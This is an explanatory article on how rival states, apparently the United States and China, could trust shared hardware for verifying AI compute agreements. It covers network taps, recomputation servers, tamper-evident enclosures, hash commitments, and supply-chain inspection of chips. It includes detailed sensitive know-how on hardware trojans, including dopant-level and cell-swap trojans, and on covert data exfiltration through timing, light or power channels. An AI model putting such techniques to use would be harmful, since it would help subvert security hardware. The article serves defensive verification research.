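# How rival parties can trust shared verification hardware in AI compute agreements: manufacturing and supply-chain checks

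## Why both sides must trust the same devices

An agreement to limit AI computing would set rules for data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips in which companies and governments train and run AI models. Verification means checking that the other party follows these rules. Researchers have proposed doing much of it with devices inside the data centre: network taps, which copy the traffic on a data link so that someone can record or fingerprint it; recomputation servers, which rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results; and tamper-evident enclosures, which show a trace if anyone opens or alters them. The party that operates the data centre is called the prover, because it must show that it complies, and the party that checks its claims is called the verifier. In an agreement between the United States and China, each country would be both prover and verifier.

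A network tap copies the traffic on the fibre-optic link between a group of AI servers and the outside world. If American engineers build a tap and install it in a Chinese data centre, customers' prompts, the model's answers and any files transferred in or out all pass through American electronics. Those files may include model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, so China will want to know what else the tap does with the data. If China builds the tap instead, its secrets are safe, but the United States has little reason to believe the tap's output, because the Chinese factory could have designed it to skip whatever China prefers not to show. A tap in an American data centre raises the same problem with the roles reversed.

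Treaty drafters cannot easily leave trust in the devices for later. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed an agreement under which a coalition led by the two countries would restrict the scale of AI training. They made verification a key part of it because the parties do not trust each other.

### From the fibre link to the result

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya follows a single request through such a system. A user's prompt enters a monitored group of servers over a fibre link, and the answer leaves the same way. A passive splitter, a glass component that divides a light signal in two without any electronics, sends a copy to the tap. The tap cannot distinguish a prompt from a file transfer. It computes a hash of each group of packets, a short fingerprint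 that anyone can calculate from the data but nobody can use to recover the data.

Only the hashes leave the building. Both parties receive the same hashes, and each records when they arrive on its own clock. The tap adds no timestamps, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message. The prover also recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check whether the tap has sent anything else. The prover keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest describing what each stretch of hashes represents.

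Later, the verifier draws a random sample of hashes that includes our request. The prover must produce the original traffic and the details needed to repeat the computation exactly: the model's weights, the type of chip, the software versions, and the number of requests in the same batch. All this goes into a set of recomputation servers inside the prover's own facility, connected to outside networks only by a few controlled links. (Cankaya calls this an auditing environment; others call it an evaluation environment.) The servers hash the traffic and compare the result with the hash the verifier already holds. They also rerun the model and check that it gives the same answer. Software then judges whether the work broke a rule, for example by using a model that is not on the approved list.

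The verifier sees very little of this. It may receive only the list of hashes it asked about if the check finds no problem, or a pointer to the hashes of the suspicious data if it does. A prover that cannot supply traffic matching a hash fails the check outright. A rerun that gives a different answer is harder to interpret. The cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the parties have to investigate.

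Enclosures stop data from bypassing the tap and make it hard for anyone to reach the tap or the recomputation servers unnoticed. Cankaya treats seals as only one layer of protection and assumes that cameras, sensors or guards also watch the equipment.

### What each side could gain by rigging a device

Cankaya considers a worst case in which the prover and the verifier are each a government colluding with all its domestic companies, and both have the most advanced offensive cyber capabilities in the world. Cankaya also assumes that the prover wants to break the rules and still receive a clean result, while the verifier wants the prover's weights, code and data.

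A prover that has corrupted the tap cannot switch it off, because the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped. The tap has to keep producing hashes of plausible, innocent traffic, and the prover has to keep matching traffic ready for later challenges. This attack is demanding, but the potential gain is large because no amount of sampling will find work that never enters the record. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes captured traffic as the "ground truth" for all later checks. A verifier that has rigged the tap can already read everything on the link and needs only a way to get the data out. The most direct route is the fibre that carries the hashes, where small variations in timing or in the light itself could encode the data.

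Recomputation servers hold richer data than a tap because they work directly on weights, customer data and training data. They also need far more hardware and software, which leaves more places to hide something. A malicious prover would want a server that reports a match without doing the work. Cankaya's draft makes this harder by withholding the prover's claimed output from the machine that does the rerun, so the machine cannot copy it. A malicious verifier would try to use the results of the comparisons to send out data. A server that deliberately fails a comparison, and so blocks a result, leaks one bit, and the parties would have to agree in advance how many such faults to tolerate. The draft allows practically no leakage to the verifier from these servers and says that even a handful of bits can matter. It is less strict about a prover smuggling data to its own AI servers, because a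 very slow hidden link is of little use for large AI workloads.

Both sides need to know what can get through an enclosure's wall. A prover could use a hidden opening, or a seal that its engineers know how to reset, to run a cable past the tap or swap the tap for a lookalike. A verifier could hide an antenna or microphone in the housing, which sits close to the servers for years, to pick up the radio and acoustic signals that working electronics give off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) mentions an enclosure that destroys the chip inside it when it detects tampering. If the verifier could trigger this mechanism at will, it could cripple its rival's computing.

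### Unilateral and mutual trust

Unilateral trust is one party's confidence in a device, usually because that party controlled how it was made. Mutual trust is both parties' confidence in the same device. If two states each trust only their own tap, they have no mutually trusted device, although they may be able to build something useful from the two taps.

How much the parties must trust depends on the claim. Security engineers use the term trusted computing base for the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For the claim that the American tap sends out only hashes, the trusted computing base includes the circuit that computes the hashes, the components that convert light to bits and back, and any software on the tap. The AI servers are outside it, because the claim holds whatever they run. The claim that the hashes cover all the traffic has a different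 trusted computing base, which includes the splitter and the cabling.

A sceptical party must either make each item in the base for itself or find a way to check it, so designers try to keep the base small. Finished chips are especially hard to check because a hardware trojan, a malicious change to a circuit during its design or manufacture, can be nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya therefore adopts the rule that a party should never trust an information-processing chip that it did not have fabricated and assembled at home, whatever an inspection finds.

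### Hash commitments and the shared coin flip

The hashes in the example save space, and they also commit a party to its data without revealing it. With the common hash function SHA-256, the word "hello" gives a hash that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3, so even changing the case of one letter is detectable. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Once the verifier holds the hash of last Tuesday's traffic, the prover therefore cannot pass off different traffic as Tuesday's. When the data is easy to guess, such as a single digit, the committing party adds a long random string before hashing. Otherwise the other side could hash all ten digits and see which one matches.

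Commitments also let two parties who distrust each other make a random choice together, which they need to do whenever they sample records or choose which devices from a batch to send to a laboratory. With records, the verifier fears that the prover will steer the choice towards clean ones, and the prover may fear that the verifier will pick the most valuable ones. In 1981 the computer scientist Manuel Blum described a way for two people to toss a coin over the telephone, and it extends easily to choosing random numbers.

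Suppose there are ten records, numbered 0 to 9, and the parties will check one of them. The prover secretly picks 7 and the verifier secretly picks 5. Each writes down its name, its number and a long random string, and sends the other a hash of all three. They reveal what they wrote only after both hashes have arrived, and each confirms that the other's text matches the hash. They add the numbers, get 12, and keep the last digit, so record 2 goes to the recomputation servers.

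The order matters because if the prover had simply announced its 7, the verifier could have replied with whichever number led to the record it wanted. Under this order, a party that picks its own number evenly at random gives each record a one-in-ten chance, whatever the other party does, so neither has to rely on the other's honesty. Without the names, the verifier could send back a copy of the prover's hash, wait for the prover to reveal, and then reveal the same text. The sum would then always be even, and half the records could never be inspected. Whoever reveals last still learns the outcome first and can refuse to continue, so the agreement has to count a refusal as a failed check.

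### An adversary who must stay hidden

Cankaya argues that perfection is the wrong standard for devices, even against opponents with the resources of a state. The argument borrows a model from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but not to be caught. Such an adversary holds back when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from exposure is greater than the expected gain. If a hidden training run is worth 10 to the cheater and exposure would mean a loss of 100, the expected loss exceeds the gain at any detection chance above 10%. A state that wants to stay in the agreement and keep benefiting from the other side's restraint fits this description fairly well.

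If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the parties check *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When one record in a hundred is false, 300 checks find at least one with 95% probability. When one in a thousand is false, 300 checks find one only about 26% of the time, and reaching 95% takes 3,000. The formula does not depend on the total number of records, so a very large data centre needs no more checks than a small one for the same assurance about the false fraction.

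The formula assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If the recomputation server is rigged, that assumption fails for all 3,000 checks at once. Sampling is a good defence against a dishonest prover if the devices are sound, but it hardly protects against rigged ones.

The adversary can also build a replica of the whole system and rehearse in secret until an attack works reliably. If something then goes wrong in the real data centre, the mismatched hash does not show whether the cause was sabotage, faulty software or a cosmic ray, and a cheat that can plausibly blame a malfunction has less to fear. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a procedure of escalating disclosure that ends in a finding of either error or malice, but does not supply one. The model also fits the verifier less well than the prover, because stolen weights stay stolen after the theft is discovered,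 and a state that values them highly enough might accept exposure.

### Whether jointly trusted hardware is attainable

The main reports on AI verification agree that the threat is two-sided but disagree about how much hardware the two sides could ever both trust. Scher and Thiergart ask how a state could show that its chips are not being used for a large training run. In one method, the state accounts for the chips' working hours and lets the verifier rerun part of the declared work in a data centre that all parties are confident will not leak. Scher and Thiergart call this shared infrastructure "a tall order", and they expect the vast majority of the mechanisms in their survey to need years of research. They are still optimistic because physical inspection of data centres can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

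In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the AI chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In a full implementation, each layer could verify compliance on its own, so the agreement could survive one compromised device. They still call for hardware that both sides accept, including "mutually vetted" taps and small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. They offer a plausible answer to every obstacle they identify. But the remaining work includes building or finding suitable taps, trusted clusters and tamper-proof server enclosures, and they expect cheats to be able to get around the hardware layers until that work makes substantial progress.

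*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, takes the most confident position. It starts from deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover even that work in detail. It still concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes combines narrow-purpose verification hardware in each data centre with a separate, mutually verified data centre that runs the confidential checks.

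Cankaya would not attempt the mutually verified processors. The MIRI draft calls mutual trust in silicon "borderline impossible between rival nations" and points to nuclear arms control, where three decades of work on mutually trusted electronics produced only extremely simple chips. Under its proposal, the only parts both parties have to accept are those without digital logic, such as glass splitters, one-way optical links and enclosures. All the digital equipment belongs to one side, the other or a third party, and results go out only after a successful cross-check, which compares the outputs of devices that different parties control.

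The main dispute is over complex processors. Harack and colleagues think that two rivals could each satisfy themselves that a data centre full of them is trustworthy, while Cankaya thinks that nobody knows how to prove this. Neither has a working example. Cankaya's approach looks safer for an agreement that has to start soon, because it requires less, but it still depends on the supply chain. Each state needs at least one processor that it has its own reason to trust, and both need to know that the device in the rack is the one that left the factory. The draft treats secure setup as out of scope and lists the installation of taps and recomputation servers among its open questions.

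### Agreements and pilots by late 2026

By the end of 2026, governments had started to talk about AI, but they had agreed on little that a device could check. The United States and China took several steps that year, none of which limits computing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts new talks on AI safety among the main results of the May summit in Beijing between Presidents Trump and Xi. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that in September the two countries agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for incidents. In Shenzhen in November, the presidents agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how this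 would work.

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers called on the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Fortune (2026), the companies want a slowdown that a neutral party can verify, because a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals.

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two pilot projects. Amodo is building a system that combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded red team, whose job is to break the system, has authority over the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures. These projects can show whether the methods catch cheating, but Amodo describes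 no trial in which a device from one state had to satisfy another state's experts.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, late November 2026) also found that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. A week later, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, wrote in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that because no technical tools are ready to deploy, a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The devices would allow the data centres to start up again.

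## How chips can be subverted and what inspection can detect

Network taps and recomputation servers contain chips, and many companies help to make each chip. One company licenses out parts of the circuit, and another supplies the software that turns the design into a layout. A foundry prints the layout on silicon, and other companies package the chip, solder it to a board and load its software. A dishonest party needs access to only one of these steps to subvert the chip. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) presents a threat model that runs from design through manufacturing, evaluates existing countermeasures against it, and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It proposes several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips whose subversion would do the most harm.

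The chip inside a network tap makes a convenient example because its job is easy to state: packets go in and hashes come out.

### From circuit description to working device

Engineers describe a chip's circuit in a hardware description language, which looks much like program code, and they rarely write all of it themselves. For a tap they would probably license ready-made blocks for the fibre interface and the memory controller. The seller of a block could hide a few gates in it that change what the chip does when a particular pattern appears in the traffic. A buyer who has the source code can read it, test it and prove things about it mathematically. But sellers often deliver a block as a bare list of gates or in encrypted form, which leaves the buyer very little to read.

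Design software then translates the text into gates, decides where each gate sits and routes the wires. Corrupted software could add or swap gates. The usual check is an equivalence checker, a second program that proves the gates compute the same function as the text. A careful party would buy it from a different supplier, since a single dishonest supplier could corrupt both programs. Even an uncorrupted checker will pass a chip that computes the right function but leaks a key through its power consumption.

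The design software's final output is a layout file. According to HiPEAC's *Cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains*, the design house sends this file to the foundry, which uses it to make masks, the stencils that print each layer of the chip. The layout consists mostly of standard cells, ready-made gates that the software places by the hundred thousand. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that one employee with access to the files could replace a cell with another from the same library. The foundry would then make the altered chip in its normal production process, so this sabotage does not require a corrupt factory.

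Digital signatures and hashes can expose a change to a chip's layout file in transit. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance*, a summary of an industry talk, overstates their protection when it credits them with preventing trojan insertion. A signature shows who vouched for a file, but the foundry has to change the signed file because mask-makers reshape the patterns to suit their optics, so the mask data never matches the signed layout bit for bit.

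During fabrication, the foundry could alter the wiring, the transistors, or the impurities that determine the transistors' electrical properties. The main checks on this stage are electrical tests and microscopy, and both can miss a small, well-chosen change.

A packaging company then cuts the silicon wafer into dies, the individual chips, and seals them in housings. It could swap one die for another or add a second beside it. Modern packages often combine several dies from different suppliers, and Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues assess the risks of this in *ToSHI*. An ordinary X-ray image shows how many dies a package contains and how wires connect them, but not what logic is on them.

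Circuit boards are easier to inspect than chips because their parts are larger. Comparing photographs and X-rays with the parts list is likely to reveal an extra component, but not a component with the right label and the wrong chip inside. Such chips have reached sensitive buyers before. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) cites the US chip broker VisionTech, which was charged in 2010 with selling fakes, many of them destined for systems such as high-speed train brakes and the radar tracking in F-16 fighter jets.

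Firmware, the software stored in the device, is probably the easiest thing to alter. In principle, it is also easy to check. Both parties build it from agreed source code and compare its hash with the hash of what is in the device's memory. Reading that memory is the difficult part, because if the device reports its own contents, a rigged chip can return the expected hash whatever it is running. An inspector can read a separate memory chip directly, but usually not the start-up code fixed inside the processor. The check must also be repeated after any update.

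Adversaries at different stages of the supply chain can also work together. For example, a licensed block could contain a trigger that does nothing without a particular firmware setting. If one inspector checked only the block and another checked only the firmware, both would find their part harmless. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) examines this kind of cooperation, and Cyberagentur's *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2026), a German study, has a chapter on the case where neither the design house nor the foundry is trustworthy. According to the chip-technology company Rambus, new US defence guidance considers compromise as early as the design requirements.

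### Proofs and open designs

Formal verification means proving that a circuit has a stated property for every possible input, with software checking the reasoning. If American engineers design the tap, China would want a proof that the outgoing link carries only the hash of each group of packets, in a fixed order and at fixed intervals. The proof would cover even the one pattern that an attacker chose as a trigger, which simulation could miss because it tries only some inputs. A hash engine is a small enough circuit for such a proof to be realistic.

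A proof covers only the property that engineers write down. If they forget to require that hashes come out "at fixed intervals", a circuit that delays every thousandth hash by a nanosecond will pass, and the delays can carry a message. *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) describes "tremendous efforts" in writing properties and specifications, and critical bugs that escaped despite "100% coverage" in verification. Those bugs were presumably accidents, whereas an attacker would try to evade verification. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys AI tools for this work, which may make it practical to verify larger circuits.

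Open designs let both parties repeat the proof. With Ibex, a small open-source processor core, American and Chinese engineers can read the same code and run checks on their own computers. They then no longer have to trust the designer, only the foundry. Becker and colleagues note that no check on the design can stop a change made below the level of gates, because the design files contain no trace of it.

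### Electrical tests and fingerprints

Factories test every chip by applying input patterns and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. They choose patterns that exercise the gates in the design, which don't include a trojan's gates. If the trojan waits for one particular 64-bit value, a tester that tried a billion values a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Factory tests also miss too many ordinary faults. According to the NSF workshop report, at least ten times as many defective chips reach data centres as the industry's targets allow.

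Fingerprinting measures a chip's physical behavior while it computes. Transistors draw current when they switch, so a circuit has a characteristic pattern of power use, radio emission, heat and timing. The tester records this pattern on a chip known to be sound, runs the suspect chip on the same inputs and looks for a difference. The test leaves the chip intact, so a party can run it on every device it installs. Small trojans can be missed because sound chips also differ slightly from one another. Becker and colleagues put the smallest trojan that such methods typically find at a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the size of the chip, though instruments may have improved since then. On a chip with 1.5 million cells, that is 150 to 1,500 cells, and much smaller trojans can do serious damage.

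### Infrared light and electron microscopes

Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so a suitable camera can image a chip's circuits through its back if the package leaves the back exposed. The engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang developed a method of this kind for packaged chips. It cannot resolve single cells, as reported in the trade-press article *Researchers Spot Silicon-Level Hardware Trojans in Chips*. The light has a wavelength of about a micrometre, which is larger than an average cell on a 28-nanometre chip. (The nanometre figure names a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean denser chips.) Infrared imaging can still show that a die is the wrong size or that a large block is missing, and it takes little time per chip.

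A laboratory has to destroy the chip to see individual cells. Technicians mill and etch the chip down to the layer they want, then take thousands of overlapping images of it with a scanning electron microscope. Software stitches the images together and compares the result with the layout. X-ray imaging at a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, can reach high resolution without destroying the chip, but few parties will have ready access to one.

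The time needed to photograph a chip's layers depends heavily on its manufacturing generation. According to an article from ASM International, a society for materials engineers, one layer takes an estimated 8 hours for a 130-nanometre chip and a little over 29 days for a 14-nanometre one. The 14-nanometre images would fill 1.25 terabytes at one nanometre per pixel, covering little more than a square millimetre. NVIDIA's H100 processor measures about 814 square millimetres, so photographing a single layer at the same settings would occupy one microscope for roughly fifty years. Laboratories can use many microscopes or examine only selected areas, but small chips made on old processes are still far more practical for any device that a rival has to inspect.

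### The dopant trojan

In 2013, Becker and colleagues first presented a trojan designed to evade inspection under a microscope. It changes neither the wires nor the shapes of the transistors. Manufacturers make silicon conduct by adding traces of other elements, called dopants. Depending on the element, the silicon becomes p-type, which lacks electrons, or n-type, which has a surplus. A transistor works only if both types are in the right places.

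The simplest example is an inverter, a gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. One of its two transistors connects the output to the power supply when the input is 0, and the other connects it to ground when the input is 1. Becker and colleagues swapped the dopant in the first transistor, which permanently connected the output to the supply. They also changed the dopant at one contact of the second transistor, which cut the output off from ground. The modified gate always outputs 1, but every visible layer is identical to the original.

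They applied this to a design based on the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Encryption keys come from such generators, and guessing a 128-bit number should take on the order of 10^38 attempts. The generator produces its output by encrypting one internal 128-bit value, using another as the key. The trojan sets all the bits of that key, and all but *n* bits of the value being encrypted, to constants that only the attacker knows. With *n* = 32, there are about 4.3 billion possible outputs, and an ordinary computer can try them all. The output still looks random to anyone who does not know the constants, because good encryption scrambles even nearly identical inputs. The output passed the full suite of statistical tests from NIST, the US standards institute.

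The design also tests itself at each startup by feeding in a known sequence and comparing a 32-bit checksum of the results with a stored value. An attacker can simulate this test in advance and search for constants that give the right checksum, which takes about two billion tries on average. The self-test still catches ordinary defects, so nothing looks suspicious.

In a second design, an encryption circuit built to hide its power signature, the researchers altered two gates so that the outputs stayed correct but the power consumption depended on the secret key. In a noise-free simulation, the power use an attacker would predict from the correct key matched the simulated power use almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.997. The standard attacks they tried worked no better than before, so an evaluator running those attacks would have no reason to suspect the chip. Such a chip would be useful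 to a verifier who had hidden an antenna in the enclosure. The researchers did not manufacture either trojan, but chip companies already sell a very similar technique as protection against copying.

Becker and colleagues judged the dopant changes nearly invisible to the reverse engineering of the time. A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that an electron microscope could reveal them. They polished a 180-nanometre test chip down to the layer where the wiring meets the transistors, then imaged it. The microscope's beam knocks electrons out of the surface, leaving it positively charged. This charge pulls some of the electrons back, so a strongly charged contact looks dark. The dopants affect how easily current can reach a contact through the silicon below, and therefore how strongly the contact charges. Each of the four combinations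 of dopant and surrounding silicon produced a different brightness.

So the original claim was wrong, at least for that generation of chips. But the test chip contained an array of cells made for the purpose, and the test didn't require finding a handful of altered transistors among millions. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that telling all four combinations apart takes four times the magnification and up to 16 times as many images. Their example encryption core would need over 1,200 images instead of 77.

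Progress since then has been piecemeal. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) used the same effect on 40-nanometre chips, but to read stored data rather than to map dopants. An October 2026 talk, *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging*, presented equipment that strips layers and photographs them without exposing the sample to air, which would contaminate it. Dorschel and colleagues still expect uniform dopant-sensitive images of a whole die to be expensive and difficult. As the 2025 paper shows, a microscope that can find a trojan can also read out keys, so a tap should hold no secrets when inspectors take it to a rival's laboratory.

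### Four real chips against their design files

The best public test of microscope inspection is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. They took four working chips from successive generations, for which they had the original layout files, and split into two teams. The red team made ten changes to each chip's file, adding four cells where the original had only filler and replacing six cells with different ones. It edited the files because a finished chip can't be rebuilt, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. The blue team then had to find the changes by comparing the chips with the edited files, without being told what had changed or where. Changing the file works as well for this comparison as changing the chip, because the file and the chip differ either way.

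The blue team etched away the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer and divided the image into individual cells. To find additions, software looked for vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots in logic cells but not in filler. To find replacements, it compared each cell with a model of the expected cell.

| Generation | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
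|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | about 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, with 517 false alarms. Dust and debris obscured 161 cells, and on the smallest chip a single hair could hide a whole row. Someone has to check every false alarm. That is manageable for one chip, but under a treaty the two sides could also dispute each doubtful cell. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, which had only six replacements, too few to give a reliable detection rate. The team suspected that poor images caused the misses. One of the researchers told COMPAMED, a trade fair, that a better microscope would cost millions of dollars.

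Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same photographs in 2026 to find out whether that investment would help. For each type of cell, they lined up 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removes dust and noise. They then scored how closely the vias matched in every pair of cells with the same width but different functions, where 1 means that all the vias coincide. The average was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older generations and 0.5 at 28 nanometres, so cells look more alike on the newest chip, regardless of image quality. Five pairs at 28 nanometres had identical patterns, as did one pair each at 90 and 40. The 65-nanometre library had no perfect match, but its closest pair scored 0.97.

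Most of the lookalikes are opposites, such as an inverter and a buffer, which passes its input through unchanged. An attacker who inverts one signal at the right point can reverse a security decision. Dorschel and colleagues demonstrated this on layouts of Ibex, an open-source processor core, but did not manufacture the chips. They replaced three cells in a 65-nanometre layout and two in a 28-nanometre one. The circuit that controls access to protected functions then always granted it, so any program could read the processor's secrets. A simple test that tries a forbidden operation would expose this backdoor. A backdoor that stays inactive until triggered would need many more changes.

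The reanalysis method found all 40 of the original changes, including the three that the first team had missed, but it raised many more false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip. Designers can also avoid the pairs of cell types that look identical. Barring the nine cell types involved from the 28-nanometre design increased its area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker can still insert one of the barred cells, but it stands out because the design contains no lookalike for it to replace. Any party that commissions a chip for verification should bar these cells, since doing so adds so little area and power use.

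Neither experiment covers changes to dopants or a dishonest designer, and neither tests manufacturing processes finer than 28 nanometres. The processors in recomputation servers are several generations newer. Dorschel and colleagues predict that lookalikes will become more common as cells shrink, which is plausible, but they based this on only one 28-nanometre library.

### Where a reference sample comes from

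Most of these methods compare the suspect chip with a reference. Fingerprinting depends on a chip known to be sound, called a golden chip or reference sample, because simulations are often not accurate enough to predict how an untampered chip will behave. Becker (2013) raised the problem of obtaining one in the slides for a talk on the dopant trojan, writing "How to get it?" beside a drawing of the reference chip.

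A laboratory can show that a chip is sound only by taking it apart, so the chip is no longer available for comparison. The laboratory can instead record the power use and emissions of, say, ten chips before delayering all ten and inspecting them under a microscope. If it finds nothing wrong, it keeps the recordings as the reference. The recordings are only as trustworthy as the microscope inspection. If all ten chips have a trojan in their dopants and the laboratory did not check the dopants, the recordings will include the trojan's effects, and every other chip with that trojan will match them.

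Inspectors can compare a chip with its layout file instead of with a second chip. Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2026), a trade magazine, describes engineers doing this in everyday fault-finding because imaging a second, defect-free sample would take too long. Two rivals using this method must both be satisfied that the design in the file is harmless, which proofs and open designs can help establish, and both can keep the file's hash to detect any later substitution. They also need to know what each cell in the foundry's library should look like, and foundries guard their libraries closely. Puschner and colleagues used one cell of each type on the chip under test as the model for the others. This works when an attacker has changed a few cells, but it would fail if the foundry had altered every cell of one type in the same way, for example to make them all leak information through their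 power use.

Each party could instead have the same open design made in a factory it controls and use that chip as the reference. The chips should produce the same outputs, and any difference would be worth investigating. Their fingerprints will differ, however, because the factories use different cells and processes, so it would be hard to tell a trojan from an ordinary difference between factories. The best reference for imaging therefore seems to be a layout file that both sides have examined, and the best for fingerprints seems to be recordings from chips that a laboratory later took apart.

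### Field-programmable chips

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) leaves the factory as a grid of small logic blocks and switchable wires, with no final circuit. The owner later loads a configuration file that sets what each block computes and how the blocks connect. The argument for using an FPGA in a tap is that a foundry cannot sabotage a hash circuit if it does not know where on the chip that circuit will be.

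The argument is strong against the trojans described above. The attack on the random-number generator fixed particular storage cells at particular values, and the Ibex backdoor inverted two or three specific signals. On an FPGA, those signals have no fixed location until the owner loads the configuration, and the owner can randomize the arrangement for each device after buying it. The owner can also load two copies of the circuit in different places and compare their outputs. Inspection should be easier too, because the grid repeats the same tile thousands of times and a laboratory can compare the tiles with one another.

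But large parts of an FPGA are fixed circuits, identical in every unit, that load the configuration, support debugging and drive high-speed links. The foundry knows exactly where they are. In a tap, all the traffic passes through the link circuits. A trojan there could detect a pattern in the data and then vary the timing of the outgoing signal, and its designer would not need to know anything about the hash circuit. A trojan in the loading circuit could read and change the entire configuration file.

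Under a treaty, the maker would also know more about how its chips will be used. Both governments would have studied the tap's design, so a maker under pressure from one of them would know that its chips will compute a particular hash function. Standard hash functions contain well-known constants that a loading circuit could search for.

The software is also a risk, because the FPGA maker's own tools usually produce the configuration file and must process the whole circuit to do so. A trojan in the design works on an FPGA as well as on any other chip. Becker and colleagues mention an annual contest at NYU-Poly, an engineering school in New York, in which students hid trojans in an FPGA design and tried to evade detection. For some FPGA families, both parties can use open-source tools to build the file independently and compare hashes. For many of the fastest devices, the file format is not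 fully public, so the parties would depend on the maker. The owner's ability to reload the chip is also a weakness, since anyone who gains access to it after delivery may be able to reload it too.

An FPGA therefore makes sense for a party that worries about a targeted change at the foundry but has its own tools and reason to trust the fixed circuits. It is much less useful to a party whose rival controls the manufacturer. Cankaya's rule that a state should trust only processing chips made at home has no exception for chips that, like FPGAs, arrive blank.

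### From one clean chip to the next

Photographing every layer of a tap chip and checking its dopants destroys the chip, so the tap in the data centre has to run on a different one. Even if the laboratory finds no tampering, inspectors have to assume that the factory treated both chips alike to conclude that the second is clean.

A dishonest factory has several ways to alter only some of its chips. Masks usually carry many copies of a small chip side by side. If the factory altered one copy in twenty, a laboratory that examined a single chip would have a 95% chance of picking an unaltered one. The factory could also run a few wafers with a different dopant mask, or edit single chips with a focused ion beam, a tool that engineers use to repair prototypes. The packaging company could take some of its dies from another batch. Serial numbers do not help much, because a dishonest factory can give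 an altered chip a genuine number.

In *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, an online discussion hosted by the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, one participant thought destructive methods were the most potent available but also the hardest to build a protocol around. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* is more optimistic and describes a verifiable chip supply chain as within reach because research already exists on parts of it. Inspectors still need a way to link the chips they destroy to the chips they keep. Random selection partly provides this, because a factory that cannot predict which chips will go to the laboratory cannot reserve clean ones for it, but it gives only a probability that the remaining chips are clean.

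The parties can also fingerprint the chips by recording the power use and emissions of every chip before sending some to the laboratory. They can then check whether the chips they keep behave like the ones the laboratory found clean. This would probably expose a substituted die or a large added circuit, but not a difference of two cells, which would be lost in the ordinary variation between chips.

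## What nuclear arms control learned about shared measuring equipment

Nuclear weapons laboratories faced the problem of trusting shared electronics decades before anyone proposed a network tap to verify AI agreements. Since the late 1980s, they have tried to build an instrument that one state could use to measure another's warhead and that both would trust. They have produced several working prototypes, but none has been used to confirm a warhead under a treaty.

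### A true answer about a secret object

Arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow have mostly relied on counting missiles, submarines and bombers, which inspectors can do without learning how a warhead works. New START, which expired in February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads but gave inspectors only simple neutron counters. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains that these counters served mainly to confirm that no nuclear material was present. A treaty that also covered warheads in storage would need a way to confirm that an object offered for dismantling is a real warhead, because a state that passed off dummies could secretly keep the weapons or their plutonium.

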